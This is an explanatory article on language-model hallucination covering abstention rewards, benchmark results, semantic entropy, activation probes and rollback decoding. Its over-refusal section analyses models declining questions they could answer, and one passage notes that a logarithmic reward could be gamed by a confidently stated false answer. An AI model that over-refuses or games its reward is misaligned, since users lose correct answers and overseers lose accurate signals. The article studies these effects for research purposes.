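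A right-or-wrong reward can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. In one common method, the model writes a group of replies to the same question, and the algorithm makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average is 0.25, so training discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. If a question is so hard that no reply answers it correctly, every reply earns 0 and nothing changes, so the model doesn't learn to abstain on such questions.

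*TruthRL* (2025) uses three rewards instead: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the same group of eight, the average is now −0.25. Abstentions are 0.25 above it and wrong answers 0.75 below, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. An abstention's margin above the average rises to 0.875 if the other seven replies are all wrong. If six replies are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.625, so abstaining is below average again and the model is pushed towards answering. On four benchmarks that require extensive factual knowledge, *TruthRL* reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

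These rewards are equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5. A developer who wants a more cautious model can raise the threshold to 0.75 or 0.9 by changing the reward for a wrong answer from −1 to −3 or −9.

There is good evidence that reasoning training doesn't have to raise the error rate. On ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on, OpenAI found incorrect claims at a rate of 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The rate for the companion model gpt-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, was 9.6%. More reasoning when answering doesn't seem to raise the error rate either. On the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three levels of effort. From the lowest level to the highest, accuracy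 rises from 77% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 67, so wrong answers fall slightly, from about 13% of all questions to about 12%.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A fixed penalty builds one level of caution into the model, which is awkward if a novelist and a pharmacist both use it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state how confident they were and left the decision about abstaining for later. After each answer the model writes a number q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

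c − (q − c)²

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence loses 1. At q = 0.5, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts of rain. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as:

p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its real chance of being right, p. At p = 0.6, for example, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. So the model has no reason to choose a worse answer just because its chance of being right is easier to state accurately.

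Some well-known scoring rules would fail here. Suppose the reward subtracted a logarithmic penalty, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model that had an even chance of being right and reported it honestly would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it was sure was false and stating a confidence of 0. The Brier version avoids this because an honest attempt never has a negative expected reward.

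The researchers tested the reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 0.37. The gap would be about the same if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.03, with accuracy at 62%. The gap was wider on kinds of questions absent from training.

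Good calibration isn't enough to make abstention useful. A model's confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that was right 63% of the time and reported 63% confidence on every question would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to choose which answers to withhold.

### How far released models have moved

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, with an accuracy of 57%. But *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* notes that the model gave wrong answers more often than its peers and abstained less often. The lowest hallucination rate at the time was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models are now at 4%, although the questions have changed since April.

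The clearest case is Terra, OpenAI's line of cheaper models. Reported AA-Omniscience results give GPT-5.6 Terra an accuracy of 42.3% and a hallucination rate of 89.4%. For its successor GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, they are 47.6% and 34.5%. Since the rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, it helps to convert everything into shares of all questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
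|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.3% | 51.6% | 6.1% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.6% | 18.1% | 34.3% | 72% |

Wrong answers fell by 33.5 points. Right answers rose by only 5.3, and the other 28.2 points went to abstentions and partly right answers. So the new model does know somewhat more, but most of the improvement came from holding back. (This assumes that both models faced the same questions. Most models score lower on the newer set, so if only GPT-6.1 Terra took that one, the figures probably understate its gain in accuracy.)

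With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the net score rises from −9.3 to 29.5, a large improvement. With a stricter penalty of three points, GPT-6.1 Terra would still score about −7, slightly worse than a program that always abstained.

OpenAI has published little about how it did this. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* claims "a significant step up on factuality and coding" in a heading. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the larger model, describes alignment work from choosing pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning, but doesn't connect this work with hallucination. Its section on hallucination reports only results. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, and was less likely to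 repeat the flagged error. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the same test for GPT-6.1 Terra.

In another test in the Astra card, OpenAI gave the models a broken search tool and tasks that would normally need a web search, then counted how often the models' final replies didn't mention that the tool was broken. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

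OpenAI also has an internal hallucination benchmark, and its results are harder to trust. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, then 2%, then 4.2% again, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and run. Astra's rate was clearly lower than Sol's in every copy, so Astra probably does hallucinate less on this benchmark. The exact rate is less certain because the system card doesn't give the number of test items, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini.

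### Are incentives the root cause?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues directly against the incentives explanation. It attributes hallucination to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. On this view, a transformer stores associations between words and has no representation of the world to check them against. Where the training text is thin, it has to fill the gap with fluent text, and the paper argues that no change to rewards, prompts or fine-tuning can stop this. It proposes a separate component that checks each claim against a store of facts and blocks unsupported claims.

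The two sides agree on more than the title suggests. Both think that models make false statements about subjects with little training text, and Kalai and colleagues try to prove this in their account of pretraining. They use incentives only to explain why the false statements survive post-training. The two sides still disagree about whether training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

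The Terra figures are strong evidence that a language model can abstain instead of guessing, at least much of the time. AA-Omniscience is closed-book, so GPT-6.1 Terra could not look anything up, yet it gave wrong answers to about a third as many questions as the older model. It left many questions unanswered, which would be hard to explain if a language model could only fill gaps. HALT also supports this conclusion, and its training method, unlike Terra's, has been published. A weaker form of the rebuttal still holds, though, because GPT-6.1 Terra answered 18.1% of the questions wrongly, and nothing in its results suggests that more training of the same kind would bring that to zero.

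The figures also don't prove that benchmarks caused the guessing. OpenAI could have changed the rewards, the fine-tuning examples or the amount of reasoning, and the before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Separating them would require training the same base model twice on the same questions, changing only the reward for abstaining. The *TruthRL* comparison is close to this, and it supports Kalai and colleagues. But it used much smaller models, and it tested the reward used in training, so it is only indirect evidence about the leaderboards they blame.

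### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a question that it would have answered correctly. The hallucination rate doesn't count this as a fault.

Some over-refusal is unavoidable if a model can't tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. A model that can tell the two halves apart answers only the first half and averages 0.3 points per question. A model that can't would be right half the time if it answered everything, and would lose an average of one point per question. It therefore does best by always abstaining, even though it would have answered the easy half with 90% accuracy, which amounts to right answers on 45% of the whole test.

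Reinforcement learning can then make the habit of abstaining permanent. If the model abstains in all eight replies sampled for a question, they all earn the same reward and the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the model. Even if the model could answer correctly, training can't reward it for doing so unless it occasionally tries.

Training that grades each answer as a whole also loses correct information. A biography with nine true facts and one false one counts as a failure, so the model may learn to decline the request entirely. HALT avoids this by deleting only the false fact. A variant keeps every claim and marks the doubtful ones "Unsure", leaving the reader to decide what to do with them.

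The system cards measure a different kind of refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it touches on a sensitive subject. OpenAI reports that Astra does this less often than earlier models and also handles harmful requests more safely. A model could do well on this measure and still say far too often that it doesn't know a fact, such as the date of a battle.

To measure over-refusal on factual questions, a tester can ask each question twice, first allowing the model to abstain and then telling it to make its best guess. The measure is the share of withheld answers that the model gets right on the second attempt. Abstaining probably lost gpt-5-thinking-mini few correct answers on SimpleQA. If o4-mini knew about as much, the extra answers it gave were right only about 4% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra withheld or only partly answered 34.3% of the questions. If one in ten of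 those would have been right as a forced guess, guessing would have raised its accuracy by 3.4 points, which would still help on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

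## What a model's internal state reveals about its errors

A model that abstains on a third of its questions is useful only if most of the answers it withholds would have been wrong. Identifying those answers requires a signal that differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers have looked for one in the probabilities the model gives its tokens, in the agreement among several answers to the same question, and in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

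Token probabilities require no extra model computation, since the model already calculates them to generate text. A program can average their logarithms over an answer, or measure how widely the model spread its probability at each step. But these measures mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may reliably give the right capital of France and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

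### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the Paris example to motivate a measure that ignores wording. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
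3. A program computes the entropy over the groups, which is low when most answers fall into one group and high when they scatter.

The simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, takes the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes:

H = −(p₁ · ln p₁ + p₂ · ln p₂ + …)

If a model gives ten answers about the year a bridge opened, and five mean 1931, three mean 1932 and two mean 1934, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

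Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model what the protein STARD10 does. Across several runs, the model gave the protein a role in the cell's skeleton, in meiosis and in lipid metabolism, so the entropy was high and the method correctly predicted an error. The method failed on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged an answer that was right.

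Such a signal is usually measured by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that doesn't group answers by meaning.

Long answers take more work, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different facts. A program splits the text into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer every question three more times. This soon takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a small classifier that estimates the semantic entropy from the model's activations, without the extra answers.

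### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier whose input is the model's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the squeezing function. The probe learns w and b from labelled examples.

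Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models write long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases, some of them with references. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens. Training also focuses on that highest score, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last two digits may be wrong.

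The results for Llama-3.3-70B, as AUROC, were:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The adapters in the last column are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They improve detection but can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps its output close to the original. The probes' training data included no medical or mathematical material, so the results in those two rows are more impressive.

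An AUROC of 0.90 still allows many errors. If the better probe's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the real items in a long factual answer, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 real names and dates and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 of the invented items and 8 of the real ones, and miss the other 6 invented items.

It is also unclear how much these probes rely on information available only inside the model that wrote the text. A probe on one model scored nearly as well on text written by a different model, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the first model's own text. This suggests that the probe works partly by using the model's general knowledge to spot errors in any text, such as a citation that looks wrong. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better, and text written by larger models was harder to check.

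Label errors limit both the training and the test. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 items. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 729 of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. The method is weakest on false relations between real things, such as a false claim that one real scientist supervised another, because neither name is invented.

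Better probes may be possible. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks outperform linear probes at the same token-by-token task, because they can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses.

### Features for known and unknown names

A probe's score can correlate with a model's errors even when the signal it measures has no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses that signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

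Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many patterns, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers tested which basketball players, films, cities and songs a model could recall facts about. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

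Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities while altering these features:

- When they raised the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player.
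- When they edited the model's weights so that it could no longer produce that feature, refusals fell sharply.
- Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could produce an invention. The unaltered model declined a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, and the altered one made up an answer.

The features also affect recall. Certain parts of the network retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and raising the "unknown" feature weakened that attention even for well-known names. Since Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, post-training seems to have reused a mechanism formed in pretraining. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

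Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Features that promote "I don't have enough information" are active for any question, and features for a familiar name suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because his name is unfamiliar and doesn't suppress the default. When Anthropic's researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

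This also explains some ordinary hallucinations. If the model recognises a name but has stored little else about the person, the familiar-name features may still suppress the default, and the model produces a plausible answer. Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers. The one they found had an AUROC of only 0.73 and also responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation".

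### Calibration and discrimination

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that hallucination persists because models lack discrimination rather than calibration. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that states the same confidence every time has no discrimination, even if it is well calibrated.

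Even a system with fairly good discrimination can lose many right answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.3, and 15 of them are right. This system is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.81, counting a tie as half.

If the system withholds every answer with confidence below 0.9, its errors fall from 40 to 5, but it also withholds 15 of its 60 right answers. Better calibration can't recover them, because the system is already perfectly calibrated. Recovering them requires a signal that distinguishes those 15 from the 35 wrong answers withheld with them.

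### The cost in valid answers

Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. The values they collected include the 0.79 average for semantic entropy, a best score of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

To see how many right answers are lost at such values, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right answers from one distribution and for the wrong answers from another that overlapped it, then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. They then raised the confidence threshold for answering until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%, which also discarded 52% of the right answers. The loss is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

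As shares of all questions, this gives:

| AUROC | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any abstention | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36% | 5% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54% | 5% | 41% | 8% |
| 0.95 | at least 71% | 5% | at most 24% | under 7% |

The last column shows that the target is fairly lenient. At 0.71, about one in eight of the answers given is still false. If the 5% limit applied to the answers given instead of to all questions, the system would have to discard far more of its valid answers, roughly 97% with the same two distributions.

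These percentages depend on the shapes of the distributions as well as on the AUROC, so two signals with the same AUROC can differ a lot at strict thresholds. Yona and colleagues recognise this and recommend publishing the whole curve of errors against valid answers, because a method that merely abstains more can otherwise appear to discriminate better.

### Is the gap fundamental?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may fundamentally "lack the discriminative power to perfectly separate truths from errors". They attribute most progress in closed-book accuracy to models storing more facts, and see little improvement in models' ability to tell stored facts from missing ones.

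Later results weaken some of their supporting evidence. They point out that longer reasoning often increases hallucination, but OpenAI's later reasoning models made fewer false claims than o3 did. They also note that truthfulness probes have performed poorly outside their training material, but the probes of Obeso and colleagues did better. Those trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of specialised probes on short questions, while those trained only on short questions trailed specialised probes on long answers by about 0.10. A third piece of evidence holds up better. Researchers trained a model to confess when it had deliberately broken a rule, and the habit did not carry over to hallucinations.

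Yona and colleagues also describe 0.95 as far above any reported method for knowledge-intensive tasks, yet Obeso and colleagues had already reached 0.98 on trivia. The two claims are compatible if trivia doesn't count as knowledge-intensive, and Yona and colleagues do set it aside as too well known, preferring questions about rare entities. The probes did much worse on SimpleQA, which has more such questions. Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Using the probe to cut its errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers, as the simulation would predict.

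Gemini 4 Carbon is a harder case for the conjecture. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it 58% correct on AA-Omniscience at high reasoning effort, with a hallucination rate of 11%. The vendor's compilation that lists Argon's scores has more precise figures for Carbon, 58.3% and 11.4% at high effort, and 48.9% and 4.2% at medium. Converted to shares of all questions, these figures are:

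| Carbon's effort | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58.3% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 7.5% |
| Medium | 48.9% | 2.1% | 49.0% | 4.2% |

Artificial Analysis measured a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, which implies that it answered about 65% of questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. Carbon's share of right answers at high effort is about 7 percentage points lower than Opus's, and its share of wrong answers is about 13 points lower.

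Carbon's 4.8% error rate is close to the simulation's 5% target, but we can't tell from the figures how many valid answers it withheld to get there. That depends on its forced accuracy, the share of questions it would get right if it had to answer all of them. If its forced accuracy is 75%, Carbon starts with the same 25% error rate as the simulated system, ends with almost the same rate, and withholds 22% of its valid answers, which is slightly better than the 28% loss at an AUROC of 0.85. If only one in ten of the withheld answers would have been right, its forced accuracy is 62%. Carbon would then have removed seven-eighths of its errors while losing only 6% of its valid answers, and its discrimination would be well above the published range.

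For Carbon to be at 0.85 or lower, about half of the answers it withheld would have to be right. (This rough estimate treats the confidence scores of right and wrong answers as two bell curves of equal width.) That would give it a forced accuracy of about 78%, close to the share that Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the leaderboard, gets right. This is possible but seems unlikely. So the published range probably understates what the best current models can do, and many of the results behind it came from GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation models.

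The mix of questions could have inflated Carbon's score. Discrimination is easier when a test combines fairly easy questions with very obscure ones, because the obscure ones are easy to recognise. A high score also doesn't show that perfect separation is possible.

A forced-answer test would settle the main uncertainty by asking Carbon for its best guess on the questions it withheld, but the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists no such results. Running the test at both high and medium effort would also explain why wrong answers fall by 55% and right ones by 16% at medium effort. If forced accuracy is the same at both levels, the model only withholds more answers at medium effort, but if accuracy drops, the shorter reasoning is finding fewer answers. Asking for a stated confidence with each guess would produce the full curve that Yona and colleagues want. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini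 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, reports that Google opened the model to general use on 10 November, so outside researchers can now run the test.

Other researchers expect better probes to close the gap because they think models already encode which statements are true. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single representation of truth covers the whole range of rare facts. But probes may not need one, since a signal for how firmly the model has stored a particular fact would separate most right answers from most wrong ones without representing truth.

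### Hedging that matches internal uncertainty

Yona and colleagues think the choice between answering and abstaining is too narrow. They propose redefining hallucination as confident error and having models express doubt in proportion to their internal uncertainty. They call this "faithful uncertainty", where "faithful" means matching the model's internal uncertainty rather than agreeing with a supplied text.

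The definition has two parts. A model's internal confidence in an answer A comes from asking the question again several times:

conf(A) = 1 − (share of new answers that contradict A)

The decisiveness of the reply, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give A from the wording alone. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over all the claims in a reply. For example, if four of ten new answers contradict "1987", the confidence is 0.6. "It was 1987" might lead a reader to a probability of 0.95, for a score of 0.65. "It was probably 1987" might suggest 0.7, for a score of 0.9. On a version that weights all confidence levels equally, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence.

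To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect that its own answers vary, and that information is available in principle for every question, whereas perfect abstention would require it to separate truths from falsehoods. Hedging also preserves valid answers. If a model has 100 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 60%, strict abstention withholds all of them, including the 60 or so that are right, while hedging gives the reader all 100 with a warning that they may be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare a model that hedges this way to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis.

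Users may prefer decisive answers to hedged ones, but a hedge can be limited to one date or one line of code. A model might also learn to hedge without tracking its actual uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a rare name comes up. Post-training can worsen calibration, so it may also damage the signal that the hedges are supposed to report.

A more basic objection is that the new definition doesn't correct any false answers. Of the 100 hedged answers, 40 are still wrong. Someone who copies the date into a form, or software that extracts it for a database, will probably leave out the hedge. If the hedge is honest, these errors may no longer count as hallucinations, but a user who needs the actual date still doesn't have it. The proposal is best understood as a way to make errors less harmful. It doesn't eliminate hallucination under a standard that requires answers to be true.

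### Why confident errors escape

Hedging also doesn't help with errors that the model makes every time. If all the new answers repeat the same falsehood, the model's internal confidence in it is 1, and stating it flatly gets a perfect faithfulness score. Yona and colleagues accept this limitation, calling such errors "honest mistakes" and leaving them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

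Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If ten answers repeat a popular myth, they form a single group with an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors from those their method is meant to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) classes semantic entropy as a detector that depends only on the model's own output distribution. Token probabilities have the same limitation, since they are high when the training text repeated a mistake often enough.

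A model's activations contain more information than its answers, so a probe (a classifier trained on those activations) can catch some errors the model makes consistently. For example, a model might give the same wrong date every time while its activations still resemble those it produces for other weakly stored facts. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe can detect kinds of error that semantic entropy can't, though it did worse overall in their tests.

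No probe can catch all of a model's errors, however good it is. Suppose every document in the training data gives a composer's birthday as 3 May. That date may be correct, or the first biographer may have misread the parish register and everyone since has copied the mistake. The training text is the same in both cases, so the same training run produces the same model, with identical probabilities, samples and activations. Any score computed from them is also identical, so a probe that flags the date when it is wrong would also flag it when it is right, unless someone had checked the register and included the correction in the probe's training labels.

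## Stopping, going back and correcting during generation

A detector can flag a false statement as soon as the model has written it, but ordinary generation can't act on the flag because it never removes a token. State-aware generation uses an estimate of the model's reliability while the model is still writing. Interruptible generation can also stop mid-answer and go back, search, ask the user or abstain.

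### How early mistakes spread

If a model begins a biography by wrongly calling its subject a chemist, the text that follows is more likely to mention a chemistry degree, a laboratory and a chemistry prize. Researchers call this snowballing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* traces the term to Zhang and colleagues (2024), who described models generating text to support an early mistake that they could identify as false when it was presented on its own.

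The same paper measured the effect in open Qwen3 models that wrote long factual answers, using a Claude model that searched the web to verify each claim. Qwen3-8B's next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one, which is 1.71 times as often. Some of this difference probably comes from the subject, since a model that gets one fact about an obscure village wrong is likely to get others wrong too. The link persisted in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but this only partly rules out that explanation, because a model may know a scientist's career well and her childhood hardly at all.

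An intervention gives better evidence that the writing process itself adds errors. As a smaller model wrote an answer, a stronger model ran alongside it. Where the two diverged sharply, software lowered the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual. In six models from three families, this cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The paper presents these figures as an upper limit, because a deployed system wouldn't normally have a stronger model available.

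Larger models are less reliable, as the paper's title suggests, only in the sense that their rate of unsupported claims rises proportionally more over the course of an answer. On one set of questions, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims were unsupported at the start of its answers and roughly 28% at the end, a rise of 153%. Qwen3-0.6B's rate rose by only 14%, from 63% to roughly 72%, but it was far less accurate throughout. Snowballing also doesn't explain all of the decline. As Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) point out in *HALLUCANA*, the first facts in a biography tend to be easier, because a model can often infer someone's nationality from their name.

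### The general loop

Methods that intervene during writing mostly follow the same steps:

1. The model writes the next stretch of text, which may be one token, ten tokens or a sentence.
2. A detector estimates how reliable that stretch is.
3. The program compares the estimate with a threshold.
4. If the stretch passes, the model continues. If it fails, the program deletes it and has the model try again, searches for the fact, asks the user for missing information, or abstains.

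Deleting text is technically easy. The program removes the last few tokens, along with the intermediate results it stored for them, and resumes generating from the earlier point. A chatbot that displays its answer word by word would have to hold back the latest few words, or its users would see text vanish.

The best response to an error depends on its cause. Trying again can work if the model has stored the right answer but happened to generate a wrong one. If the model never stored the fact, it needs to search for it. If someone asks when "the match" starts without naming a team, the model should ask which match they mean.

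Deciding when to check is harder. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, give the example of a model that has written that a bridge is "located in New". No detector can judge this until the next word arrives. They found that classifiers reading a model's activations were much better at spotting an error after the model had written its answer than at predicting one beforehand. On a set of science questions, the AUROC was 0.87 afterwards and 0.65 before. But the longer the program waits to check, the more text the model builds on the mistake.

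Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, each independently, a 300-token answer with no errors has a 95% chance of being interrupted at least once.

### Rolling back a few tokens

Guo and colleagues' Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding checks every token but doesn't immediately decide whether to go back. Small classifiers read the activations at each layer, and the program averages their outputs into a probability of error. If any of the last ten tokens scores above 0.5, the program goes back ten tokens. It then generates five possible continuations of 20 tokens each and picks the one that best combines high probability with low estimated risk. In one example, the model first places Fullers Bridge in New Zealand, then correctly places it in Australia after the rollback.

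The classifiers need labels that show where an answer went wrong, which a right-or-wrong label doesn't. Guo and colleagues therefore inserted the correct answer at each position in a wrong response and found where the model assigned it the highest probability. They labelled the token at that position as the point of error.

Checking takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Generation takes about 5% longer with no rollbacks and about 20% longer with ten.

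The benefit varied widely between models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 31.9 to 48.4 with Llama-2-7B. The score rose only from 49.7 to 52.3 with Llama-3-8B, and from 28.4 to 28.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. When Guo and colleagues replaced the classifiers with a simple comparison of the two most probable tokens, Llama-2-7B's score fell to 29.2, lower than with no rollback at all. Going back on a poor signal can therefore make answers worse, presumably because it replaces some correct text.

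A model's own signals are least useful when it is confidently wrong. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) shows a case in which a wrong token, "24", has such a high probability that it appears in answer after answer. In the paper's method, a larger model from the same family checks each new stretch of the smaller model's text. The program divides the probability that the larger model gives each token by the probability that the smaller one gave it, and weights early tokens more heavily. If the smaller model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9 and the larger one gives it 0.09, the ratio is 0.1 and the program will probably reject the year. It then tries other tokens and keeps the branches that score best. But if both models give the wrong year a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the error passes.

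With this method, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 72.4% to 80.8%, and Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 60.9% to 79.9%. Each token took 5.7 times as long as in ordinary generation, compared with 9 to 16 times for methods that write or revise several full answers. The monitors had 70 billion parameters, far more than the models they checked (Llama had 8 billion). Chang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the larger models answering alone. Some or all of the improvement may come from the monitors' greater knowledge, and it might be simpler to let them write the answer.

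Token-Guard (2026) applies a similar loop to single tokens and short fragments, and regenerates the ones that its self-check scores as risky.

### Looking ahead at critical steps

HalluCana, a method that Li, Dayanik and colleagues developed, tries to detect an error before the model writes it. A classifier first reads the model's activations at the end of the user's request, and if it predicts a mostly false answer, the program does not generate one.

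Otherwise the model starts writing, and the program steps in only when the probabilities are spread widely over many tokens. In a sentence saying that King Charles was born in Buckingham Palace, several tokens are plausible where "Buckingham" appears, but hardly any besides "Palace" are plausible after it. When the probabilities are spread widely, the program takes the three most probable tokens and has the model extend each into a branch eight tokens long, which is often enough to complete a statement. A second classifier scores each branch. The program rejects any branch with a very low score and chooses among the others by combining the score with the model's own probabilities. If it rejects all three, it writes a full stop, which ends the sentence before the doubtful detail.

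Checking at every token, instead of only at uncertain points, cut the share of prompts that received an answer from 49% to 16%. When the scores were used only to adjust the model's preferences, without rejecting any branch, the share of supported facts fell from 34% to 25%, because sometimes every available branch was false.

The check before writing takes almost no computation and accounts for nearly half of the improvement in accuracy. It seems to work mainly by detecting whether the model knows the subject. Li, Dayanik and colleagues trained one version on how often groups of names appeared together in the pretraining text, with no data on which answers were right. This version predicted the accuracy of biographies slightly better than one trained on right and wrong answers. This fits evidence from inside other models that familiar names switch off a tendency to decline to answer. The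 check may therefore miss false claims about famous people.

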